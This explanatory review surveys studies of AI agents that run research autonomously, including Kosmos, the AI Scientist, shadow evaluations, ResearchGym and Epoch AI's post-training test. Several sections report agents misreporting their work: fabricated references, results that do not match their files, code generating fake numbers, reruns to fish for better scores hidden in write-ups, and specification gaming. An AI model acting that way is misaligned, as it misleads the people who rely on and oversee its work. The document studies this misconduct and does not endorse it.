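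To tell the views apart, researchers would need the same experts to judge a series of models on comparable new tasks, with human work mixed in. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. One difficulty is that the experts' standards may change. METR suggests that maintainers may come to judge code differently as agents write and review more of it. It also considered whether human conventions about documentation and style would matter less to AI systems, which remember more and work faster, but thought this somewhat unlikely. If maintainers accept more agent-written code in 2027, the reason may be better code or more tolerant maintainers.

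## Research systems that choose their own next question

People chose the tasks in METR's studies, whereas a research system gets only a broad goal, such as explaining why certain brain cells are vulnerable to aging, and chooses its own tasks as it works. It proposes questions, ranks them, investigates the most promising with an experiment or a literature search, and saves the findings to memory. It then repeats the cycle or stops.

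Two of the best-documented systems are the AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, and Kosmos, from Edison Scientific in San Francisco. Both can run for hours without help. It is harder to tell whether they ask good questions, partly because each step of their research can fail without producing an error message.

### Where the loop can fail

A system's ideas may become fewer and more alike as a run goes on. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on financial research, counted the hypotheses that agents proposed in each round. By round 6, a DeepSeek model was down to an average of six, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol still proposed about 15. On one task, nearly all the DeepSeek model's ideas from round 2 onward were new ways to weight the same three signals, and it scored 54 points, compared with 94 for the OpenAI model. Across 28 runs, agents whose ideas varied more within a round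 tended to score higher.

Ranking ideas requires judging them before anyone has tested them. Co-Scientist, a system from Google DeepMind (2026), ranks hypotheses through a tournament that gives each one an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. When a language model is the judge, the ranking depends on the model's ability to assess arguments, which METR found to be worse than people's.

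An agent may ignore a result when it decides what to do next. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied agents built on three models from 2024 and 2025. The agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the records, and revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26%. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested for the same weakness by withdrawing or reversing the evidence in biological data. Claude agents got 95% of the original questions right, but their accuracy was only 41% when their answers also had to reflect the changed evidence. They responded more to reversed evidence when the researchers hid the gene names, which suggests that they had been relying partly on prior knowledge. This is especially harmful in research, where the most interesting data may contradict accepted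 beliefs.

Memory is a problem because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long investigation produces more than that. The scaffold therefore condenses older material. In the email investigation, it might reduce the first few hours to "labels shifted in one batch; fixed; accuracy now 89%". This summary is accurate but omits the model's earlier score of 92%, so nothing in memory would prompt the agent to investigate the remaining three-point drop.

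Some systems heavily condense their record of past work. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes a memory of about 5,000 characters, roughly two pages, that stays the same size whether the agent runs for a day or six months. It keeps only the 15 most recent decisions, so the agent could repeat a mistake it made 16 decisions ago. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four research attempts in which models lost track of their settings and finished work as sessions went on, writing the same code twice and running inconsistent experiments. When the agent wrote the papers, it relied on recent files without consulting the original hypothesis.

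Keeping an agent's full history also hurts its performance. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents in Earth science, compared several memory policies. Agents with a long but limited history scored about 14 points more than agents with a heavily compressed one, and 5 points more than agents that kept the full record. The full record contained rejected hypotheses and outdated numbers, which reappeared in later calculations. The system in *ScienceFlow* (2026) works from a condensed memory but retrieves older records when choosing an earlier point to restart from.

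Agents also stop too early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run by Qwen3.7-max that lasted about 65 seconds. The agent wrote a hypothesis and a way to refute it, said it was ready for its next instruction, and quit without running an experiment. The agents in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) tended to accept the first explanation that looked defensible and write their report after one shallow pass. New prompts didn't fix this, so the researchers added an outside program that could overrule an agent's decision to stop.

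Other agents carry on too long. Those in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) rarely stopped even after judging five searches useless, and a rule that forced them to stop raised their success rate in most of the tests. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) argues that a system should refuse to pick an explanation when every one it is considering is inadequate. For example, an agent that compares only "bad labels" with "a software bug" can find out which fits better, but both are wrong if the real cause is that the test has become harder.

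AI agents seem to have particular difficulty abandoning a failed approach. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents worked on open scientific problems with no time limit and up to five retries. All 105 submissions were incomplete or fell short of the scientist's standard. Some agents recognized shortcomings in their method but listed them as limitations instead of trying another method. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on the questions of unpublished papers. Those agents reran experiments but never gave up a failing approach and started again.

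### The AI Scientist's tree of experiments

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes a system that produces complete machine-learning papers. The system proposes ideas within a broad theme, searches the literature, and discards any idea too close to existing work. It then writes code, runs experiments, takes notes on the results, and writes the paper from those notes.

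The system organizes its experiments in a tree, where each node holds one experiment's plan, code and results, along with a critique by another model. At each step the system picks several nodes to extend. For each pick, it selects a crashed experiment with a fixed probability and tries to repair it. Otherwise GPT-4o chooses the most promising working experiment, based on its scores, training behavior and the quality of its graphs. The system writes a new version of each chosen experiment and runs these versions in parallel, for up to an hour each.

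In one run, the system tested whether slowing down part of a model's learning would stop it from relying on shortcuts, such as recognizing a digit by its color. The system built a set of colored digits, fixed a crash, and added photographs of faces and birds to see whether the result held on other data. It finished with *ablations*, experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see how much that part matters.

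The system chooses its next experiment, but within a plan that its developers wrote. Every investigation goes through four stages: a first prototype, tuning, the main experiments and the ablations. The first stage ends when a prototype runs, and the second when results are stable on at least two datasets. The last two end when the computing budget runs out, whether or not the question has been answered. After each stage, a model picks one experiment to continue from and drops the other branches. A whole run takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

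In 2025, Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell below it. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted the highest-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, as it had agreed to beforehand.

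People selected the three papers but did not edit them. The team picked the most promising outputs at each stage and chose the final three for ideas that suited the workshop, code that ran and did what the paper described, and correct formatting. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is a fair defense of the claim that a system can write such a paper. But the success rate of one in three applies to papers that people had already picked, and a user without their expertise would have had to find those papers among all the others.

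The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Lu and colleagues' own reviewers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. Three papers are also too few to estimate a success rate, since one acceptance in three is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

A single acceptance means little even for a paper written by people. In 2021 the conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees had a *balanced accuracy* of 66% when judged against each other's decisions, where 50% is chance. This measure is the average of the share of acceptances and the share of rejections that a reviewer gets right.

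Lu and colleagues also report that the system's papers improve with newer models and with more experiments per paper, as scored by an automated reviewer they built. On papers from 2025, the reviewer's balanced accuracy was also 66%, but it accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human committees. It could still track improvement from one model to the next, but its approval is weak evidence that a paper is good enough to publish.

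### Kosmos and its 20 cycles

Kosmos analyzes existing data instead of running new experiments. A scientist supplies a dataset and a goal, and the system runs for up to 12 hours. Edison Scientific's *Announcing Kosmos* explains that earlier systems could take only a limited number of steps before filling the model's context window. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe how the system addresses this with a structured record called a "world model". In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten data analyses and literature searches, adds summaries of their results to the record, and uses it to propose the next cycle's tasks. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

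Kosmos began one run with gene-activity data from the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months and the goal of explaining why cells in the entorhinal cortex are especially vulnerable to aging. It found that a gene called Atp10a was more active in these cells than in hardier ones. The literature linked the gene to flippases, proteins that keep certain fatty molecules on the inner side of a cell's membrane. Atp10a's activity fell with age, so Kosmos tested whether other flippase genes made up for the loss, and found that they didn't, because the activity of nine others fell too.

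Kosmos then followed up by proposing that the fatty molecules become exposed and mark the neurons for removal by the brain's immune cells. It checked those immune cells and found that genes involved in such removal had become more active. The team found the same pattern in another laboratory's data, though the changes were smaller. Gene activity alone can't show that the immune cells remove the neurons. Confirming that would take a laboratory experiment.

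To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports. Scientists tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They could answer "unsure" at first, but if the statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. Only one set of counts matches the published percentages.

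| Kind of statement | Number | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

With only nineteen statements, the true rate for interpretation could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. But the weakness matters because later cycles build on earlier interpretations. Each discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims, so at 79% accuracy about five would be wrong, and the reader wouldn't know which.

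Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to mistake statistically significant results for scientifically valuable ones. They also acknowledge that their grading doesn't cover whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to yield new insights, so the 79.4% measures only how well Kosmos answers its questions.

The best-known claim about Kosmos is that one run does six months of research. Seven estimates from academic groups working with the developers averaged 6.1 months. The developers' calculation gave 4.1 months, assuming that a person takes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do a data analysis. At those rates, the 1,500 papers Kosmos read would take 375 hours and its 166 analyses would take 332. More than half the total is reading, and a scientist with the same goal might read 50 well-chosen papers instead. The figure estimates how long a person would take to do the work Kosmos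 did, much of which a person might not need to do.

*When AI Does Science* (2025), an outside check of Kosmos in radiation biology, compared three of its hypotheses with random genes. Statistical testing supported one gene that Kosmos had picked out, CDO1. Another hypothesis predicted patient outcomes to some extent, but there were signs that other genes would have done just as well. Three hypotheses are too few to establish a success rate, but comparing a finding with random alternatives is a stricter test than checking whether it is accurate.

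Edison Scientific has since rebuilt the system, so the 79.4% figure describes the original version. That version sent each task to a specialized agent with hand-made tools, while the 2026 version writes its own code for the task.

### Grading 117 papers by agents

The AI Scientist and Kosmos both have elaborate scaffolds, but *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested what ordinary coding agents could do with short written guidelines. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with K2.5. Each wrote three papers in each of 13 fields of computer science, handling everything from choosing the idea to revising the text. The 117 papers cost about $9 each.

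Zhang and colleagues graded every paper in three ways. An automated reviewer from Stanford read only the manuscript. Then all three agents reviewed each paper with access to its code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper together, mainly to check whether its numbers matched the files and its references existed.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
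| Score from the manuscript alone (out of 10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with access to the files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper didn't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fabricated or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Average time per paper | 13.0 hours | 6.8 hours | 4.1 hours |

Judged on the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers looked as good as the average human submission to ICLR, which scored 5.42. But the files showed problems in two papers that a reader could not have detected from the manuscripts. One Claude Code paper claimed results on 87 test programs when the files supported only 20. A Kimi Code paper reported results that its code had generated by adding random variation to preset numbers.

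Codex avoided most fabrication by attempting less. Many of its papers were openly labeled as pilot studies and used only one small dataset or one model. Codex's average score fell slightly when Zhang and colleagues gave it eight faster processors, and they concluded that the bottleneck is experiment design.

Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference. No conference reviewed the papers, so this verdict rests on the agents' reviews and the researchers' inspection. The agents varied greatly in severity, with Codex giving an average score of 2.9 and Kimi Code 5.7. Nobody reviewed human papers in the same way, with access to their code and logs, so it isn't known how many of those would also have lost points. The high rates of fabrication are firmer evidence, because reported numbers can be checked against the results files. These rates apply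 to models from early 2026 and before, and newer ones may behave differently. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of work up to June, also found that fully automated systems don't yet consistently meet the standards of major conferences.

The study also casts doubt on automated reviewing. The Stanford reviewer approved 76% of the human papers that ICLR had accepted, but also 52% of those that ICLR had rejected. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the AAAI conference has already given an AI review to each of 22,977 papers, and that authors and committee members preferred these reviews to human ones on technical accuracy. But a reviewer, AI or human, that reads only the manuscript can be very good at finding technical errors and still miss that an experiment never took place.

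### Whether later questions are as good as earlier ones

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a system's questions get better or worse during a run. To test this, experts would need to rate questions from early and late in the run without knowing which were which. They would also need to rate questions that human researchers proposed at the same points, for comparison, because good questions may become harder for anyone to find.

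Later cycles of Kosmos appear to have added less than early ones. The academic groups reported that valuable findings kept accumulating up to cycle 20, but their estimate of the equivalent research time only about doubled from cycle 5 to cycle 20. If the first five cycles were worth three months of research and all 20 were worth six, an early cycle was worth, on average, three times as much as a later one. In a separate run of 35 cycles, the team found that the discoveries from cycle 8 made a more cohesive story than those from cycle 35. People then wrote new titles and summaries based on the cycle 8 report, and Kosmos produced the final version from those and the full set of results.

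Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) give a more detailed record in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. They had one agent spend about ten weeks improving the design of an image-recognition model. The agent tested roughly a hundred hypotheses one at a time and kept a change only if it raised the model's accuracy. The first 42 hypotheses went as follows.

| Hypotheses | Share that raised accuracy | Average gain when they did |
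|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 67% | 5.71 points |
| 7 to 13 | 71% | 0.32 points |
| 14 to 42 | 21% | 0.17 points |

The decline doesn't prove that the later ideas were worse, because little improvement remained to be found. The first hypothesis alone raised accuracy by 21 points, and by the thirtieth the model was at 95%. The agent failed to notice this and change its approach, and it kept adjusting settings until the researchers gave it access to the literature and allowed it to change the code more freely. The share of hypotheses that changed the code then rose from 5% to 76%, and the success rate recovered to 38%. Near the end of the project, the agent called in its notes for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation on the same design.

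Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of this on their own rule. An agent that must discard every change that doesn't help immediately has little reason to try a bold idea that might take several steps to work. With only one run and one agent, they can't separate the effect of the rule from the agent's own tendencies.

In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 agents for up to 107 hours on 13 long, automatically scored tasks, such as designing a very small image classifier. Eight runs on one task leveled off at final scores between 68 and 100, and the gaps remained despite much more computing. The researchers mapped the submissions by how similar their methods were and found that each run had mostly stayed in one region, which they call an "idea basin".

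To fix this, they cleared the agent's chat history at intervals but kept all its files. On 11 of the tasks, this alone raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.55, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The old conversation itself seems to have hurt the agent's performance. A shortage of good ideas can't explain the difference, because clearing the history changes neither the work already done nor the improvements left to find.

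Starting four fresh copies each time and continuing with the best raised the score to 0.71. This suggests that scaffolds can do a lot to keep late ideas productive. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the scaffold hardly mattered, but they compared only two common designs, neither of which restarts the agent this way. Choosing the best of four copies is easy when a program can score them, but on an open-ended question someone would have to judge which had the most promising idea.

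## Controlled tests on open research questions

In a *shadow evaluation*, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. They are often the people best able to judge it because they have already spent months on the question. Since the paper is unpublished, the agent can't find the answer on the web or remember it from training. Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues introduced the method in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), arguing that automatic scoring works only for verifiable tasks and that blind peer review doesn't reveal how many failed papers a system wrote before one was accepted.

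### Two questions and six days

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. One, from a team that included David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, was about the "personas" of language models, meaning their stable patterns of behavior. Training a model on cheerful text, for example, shifts its internal numbers, or *weights*, in a particular direction. The agent had to find out whether such shifts can be used as coordinates to measure, combine and control a model's traits.

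The other paper, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and colleagues, concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data such as patient records. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples they work from. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off only when accuracy has fallen, and that works without the correct answers for the new data. For example, the predictions might stay just as accurate if a hospital switched from pounds to kilograms, but might become less accurate if it began to treat much older patients. The alarm also had to use a property specific to these models.

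A separate agent worked on each question. Both used Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with $3,000 for calls to Anthropic's models, an additional budget for graphics processors, and access to the web. They had five days, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six. The agents could delegate work to *subagents*, helpers that start with a fresh memory. One subagent reviewed each draft and saw only the paper itself, and three outside AI tools also provided reviews. People repaired the scaffold, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but gave no scientific direction.

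The human authors rejected both papers.

| | Persona paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, the detector agent traced the fault to a missing directory. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but none did. The human authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting. The persona agent, for example, found that a model trained only on the style of harmful answers did not start giving harmful ones.

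### Five failures in the logs

Kirgis and colleagues traced the rejections to five problems: poor judgment about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to flaws in the design, failure to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and drift from instructions.

The persona agent showed poor judgment in choosing its evidence. It picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "verbose", and the results no longer held when it tried ten. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with that trait. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so this measure could overstate the agent's control over the trait. Africa recommended starting from an established set of personality traits instead.

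The detector agent received good criticism but made little use of it. It had tested six signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that such signals offer no advantage. Nguyen called this "proof by example", and the agent's own reviewer had likewise objected that six failures don't rule out a seventh signal that works. A creative researcher might have responded by designing a new signal or a stronger test, but the agent mostly narrowed its claims and added caveats over ten rounds of review, each ending in a "weak reject". This left little to publish, though Nguyen praised the paper's honesty about its limitations.

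The same run shows the failure to abandon a dead end. The agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never looked for another. Instead, it changed the goal from building a detector to arguing that nobody could build one of the kind requested. It could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. Both agents routinely used subagents for other work but rarely to start over.

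The agents also misjudged their time and money. Each could check its remaining budget at any time, but both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents learn from human writing how much a person can do in an hour, and fail to account for being able to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

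Finally, the agents acknowledged explicit instructions early on and later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them unread. Each agent had one paid credit for the best outside review tool, and one agent never used it. Kirgis and colleagues attribute these lapses to the scaffold, which repeatedly condensed old material.

Early decisions about what to do next caused many of the problems. In pilot runs, agents had settled on an approach too soon, so Kirgis and colleagues told them to explore for longer and barred them from writing for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. The persona agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but after a quick test of one gave some positive results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It had also aimed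 to show that a trait would carry over to behavior it hadn't trained for, but dropped that claim after one early test found no effect.

Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They tried their boldest idea first and tested each idea on small or artificial data, where a good idea can easily appear to fail. Suppose two of an agent's ideas would work, but its small tests detect a working idea only a quarter of the time. The agent would then reject both 56% of the time (0.75²). Africa saw the persona agent's hypotheses become "narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

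Some of the follow-up decisions were good. When a test on a second model seemed to overturn the detector agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The persona agent gave its method and a rival one the same training budget, and accepted the result even though it contradicted the paper's main claim. The agents were good at checking whether a result was correct, but much worse at considering whether the project was still worth pursuing.

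### How much two rejections prove

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents succeed. Before the test, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. If that estimate were right, both papers would fail about half the time. The logs are better evidence than the success count, because the same failures appeared in both main runs and two earlier pilots.

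The graders may also have favored their own answers. Africa commented that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave this out of a real review. A member of Kirgis's core team had co-written the human detector paper. But the AI reviewers, which had not seen the human papers, raised many of the same objections, including one about the hand-picked traits. This agreement only modestly supports the graders' judgment, because the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft it saw and might have rejected a good paper.

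In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, members of the study's core team acknowledge that they are known for their position on self-improving AI and superintelligence, and that this could have influenced the study. Some of their co-authors disagree with them about why the agents failed. These co-authors think the agents became locked into an early belief, rather than lacked creativity. If they are right, restarting with a cleared memory might help, as it did on the automatically scored tasks in *Fork-and-Flush*.

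The scaffold could also have been at fault. A software conflict forced it to reset the detector agent's session 14 times and the persona agent's five times, and each reset lost some of the agent's memory. To check, Kirgis and colleagues gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent used a real dataset with shifted data, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts, but it still made no novel contribution. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and leaving only a few hundred dollars to write the paper.

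The human authors had far more than six days and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that extra time would have changed the result, because the graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments and the agents left much of their budgets unspent. Their argument is reasonable, but the agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have pushed them toward papers with negative results.

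The study shows that these agents fell well short of a good conference paper. It had no human control group, so it isn't known how many capable researchers new to the question would have written an acceptable paper in the same six days.

### Fifteen attempts at five published problems

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested how much an agent's results vary when it repeats the same research problem. They took five papers that had won distinctions at leading conferences in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the scoring program and the older methods it had improved on. The agent had to invent a method that beat the best of these, known as the *baseline*. It couldn't reach the original papers online.

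An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each problem three times, with a limit of 12 hours and $10 per run. The table gives one main measure for each problem, and higher is always better.

| Problem | Average of three runs | Best run | Baseline | Human method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new image categories without forgetting old ones | 30.8 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Splitting materials-science text into units | 14.0 | 41.9 | 84.4 | 85.4 |
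| Matching images to text | 37.4 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Explaining predictions about time series | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Learning from replayed experience | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

The agent beat the baseline in only one of the 15 runs. In that run, on time series, it also beat the human method on the measure shown, but it scored below even the baseline on the problem's other measure. Averaged over both measures, it scored about 7% higher than the human method. One success in 15 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to 32%. Scores also varied widely between runs. On image categories, the best of the three runs scored 80.4, while the average was 30.8.

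Each problem consisted of several sub-tasks, usually the same method applied to different data, and the agent completed only 26.5% of them on average. Progress usually leveled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each problem another 12 hours and $10, but this didn't help much, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries.

Repeated runs did not produce a variety of ideas either. In more than 20 runs on the image-category problem, every method added a small set of adjustable weights to the model and penalized changes to the important ones. The agent gave these near-identical methods different names, such as CoSiLoRA and ELoRA. This limits the value of running an agent many times and keeping the best result, because the extra runs may all explore the same idea.

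To see whether finding ideas was the main obstacle, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the core idea of each human method. The agent still didn't beat the baselines. On the replay problem, it correctly described a program that would generate artificial experience for training, but the program it built never generated any. They concluded that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than finding one.

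Their own figures suggest the hints did help somewhat. The average score rose from 39% to 53% of the human method's score, and the share of sub-tasks completed roughly doubled. But the agent ran only once on each problem with a hint, and its scores vary so much between runs that chance could explain the improvement.

GPT-5, which came out in 2025, well before Opus 4.8, made basic engineering mistakes in *ResearchGym*. In one run it launched three experiments in parallel, saw that their logs were empty, assumed they had failed and canceled them after 52 minutes. The agents in the shadow evaluations handled this kind of engineering work without help, which suggests that agents became considerably better at it between the two tests, though the tasks and scaffolds also differed.

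### Reinventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested newer models on a similar but larger problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which agents had to invent a technique for *post-training*, the stage that improves a model's skills after it has learned from a large body of text. The target to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method from human researchers that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not been exposed to.

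*Test-Time Self-Distillation* describes SDPO, a method that uses a model as its own teacher. Suppose a model writes a program that crashes with an error message. Given the message, the same model can better predict how the program should have been written. SDPO then trains the model to make those better predictions without the message. Each failure therefore provides more detailed guidance than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the training signal might be only that the program failed.

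Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, no internet access, and a strong existing method as its baseline. Epoch AI measured success as a share of the human improvement:

share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 70, an agent's method that scored 60 would have achieved half of SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain, or a score of 57 in this example. But the method made training much slower, and Sol had raised its reported score by rerunning nearly identical experiments. When Epoch AI compared methods after similar training times and excluded the reruns, the share fell to 15%, or a score of 53. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

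By the time Epoch AI finished the study, newer models were available whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score of any model by building on a partial version of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO when describing its method, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original score.

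This is similar to what happened with the hints in *ResearchGym*, and it suggests that knowing a good idea isn't enough even for models of late 2026. Fable 5.1's decision also resembles the early rejections in the shadow evaluations, except that SDPO was already known to work. A new method often fails at first because of a bug or a bad setting, so an agent has to judge whether the problem is the idea or only its implementation.

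The 15% figure compares Sol's result with that of SDPO, a human idea that worked well enough to publish, so it doesn't show that Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher. Many human ideas don't work that well. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same baseline and the same 3,000 hours, and some would probably gain nothing. The test also used only one human method, and another might have been easier or harder to match. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

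### Overstated results

Both agents in Epoch AI's test made their results look better than they were. Identical training runs give slightly different scores, so an agent that runs a useless method many times and reports the best score will seem to have improved something. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true mean. In the example above, that difference would look like nearly 8% of the human gain.

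The transcripts show that both agents knew this. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's left them out. Both agents described their mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and barely credited the earlier work that their own reasoning shows they had used. Few of their statements were false, but the write-ups would have misled a reader. Owen and Bye aren't sure whether to call this deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. They point out that a person would have to check all of such an agent's research, which reduces its value.

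GPT-5.6 Sol behaved much better on the detector question, where it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their main runs either. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught each case.

One possible explanation is that the two tests rewarded different things. Epoch AI asked for a method that beat a baseline score, so an honest report of no improvement would have counted as a failure, and an agent could easily raise its score by rerunning a method until it got lucky. In the shadow evaluations, an agent could write an honest paper about a negative result. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same agent the same question under both kinds of instructions.

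A more skilled model isn't necessarily more honest. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest in which Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tried to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one processor. Fable 5 did best at the task but also stood out for *specification gaming*, another name for reward hacking.

### Agents against 24 human experts

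The strongest evidence that agents can direct research comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which had human controls. It measured "experimental taste", the ability to design a series of experiments on a given problem and draw the right conclusions from them. Experimental taste is largely the ability to choose good follow-up questions.

Sherburn wrote eight new problems typical of advanced AI research and recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each problem. The model being tested planned the experiments, and a separate coding agent carried them out and reported the results. The coding agent was the same for every model. Each attempt ran until it had used 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI processor, or 120 hours had passed.

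The score is a *compute multiplier*. A model that matches the best expert's result on a problem with half as much computing for its experiments has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of 20 models, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). If an expert needed all 40 processor hours, Opus 5.5 would typically have matched the expert's result after about 17. Each attempt also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

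This test seriously challenges the view that agents can't choose their next experiment well. It uses a newer model than the shadow evaluations did and compares it with people working on the same problems. But the design removes two weaknesses that hurt agents elsewhere. Attempts run until the budget is gone, so a model can't quit early, and the coding agent does the engineering. Sherburn calls the problems open-ended because there are many ways to approach them, but they come with a score, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as a good result.

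The human baseline also relied on few experts, three per problem on average, and the best of ten would probably have set a higher standard. At the lower end of the interval, 1.15, performance is only slightly better than the experts'.

How fast agents are improving depends on the measure. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have continued to double about every 14.6 months. The two rates can differ because large savings in computing may improve the result only slightly. If a score rises by five points each time the computing doubles, for example, a model with a multiplier of 2.3 would finish only six points ahead of an expert with the same budget. The three-month figure is more relevant to a company whose research is limited by computing, and the 14.6-month figure to someone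 who wants to know how good the final result will be.

Two other recent tests gave the agents less help and had worse results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell below the target on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges that Synthetic Sciences released in November. The agents had 12 hours and access to H100 processors. Unlike in *TasteVal*, they had to develop their own experiments and measures of success.

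The other test weakens the objection that only older models fail. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its overall ranking of AI capabilities. Work at a research group isn't all research, and an all-or-nothing standard can hide a lot of progress, as it did when maintainers reviewed agents' code. But the result is compatible with *TasteVal*, because a model may plan experiments better than an expert when someone else has set the problem, the score and the stopping point, and still do unacceptable work when it has to decide those things itself.

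## AI discoveries and how far people directed them

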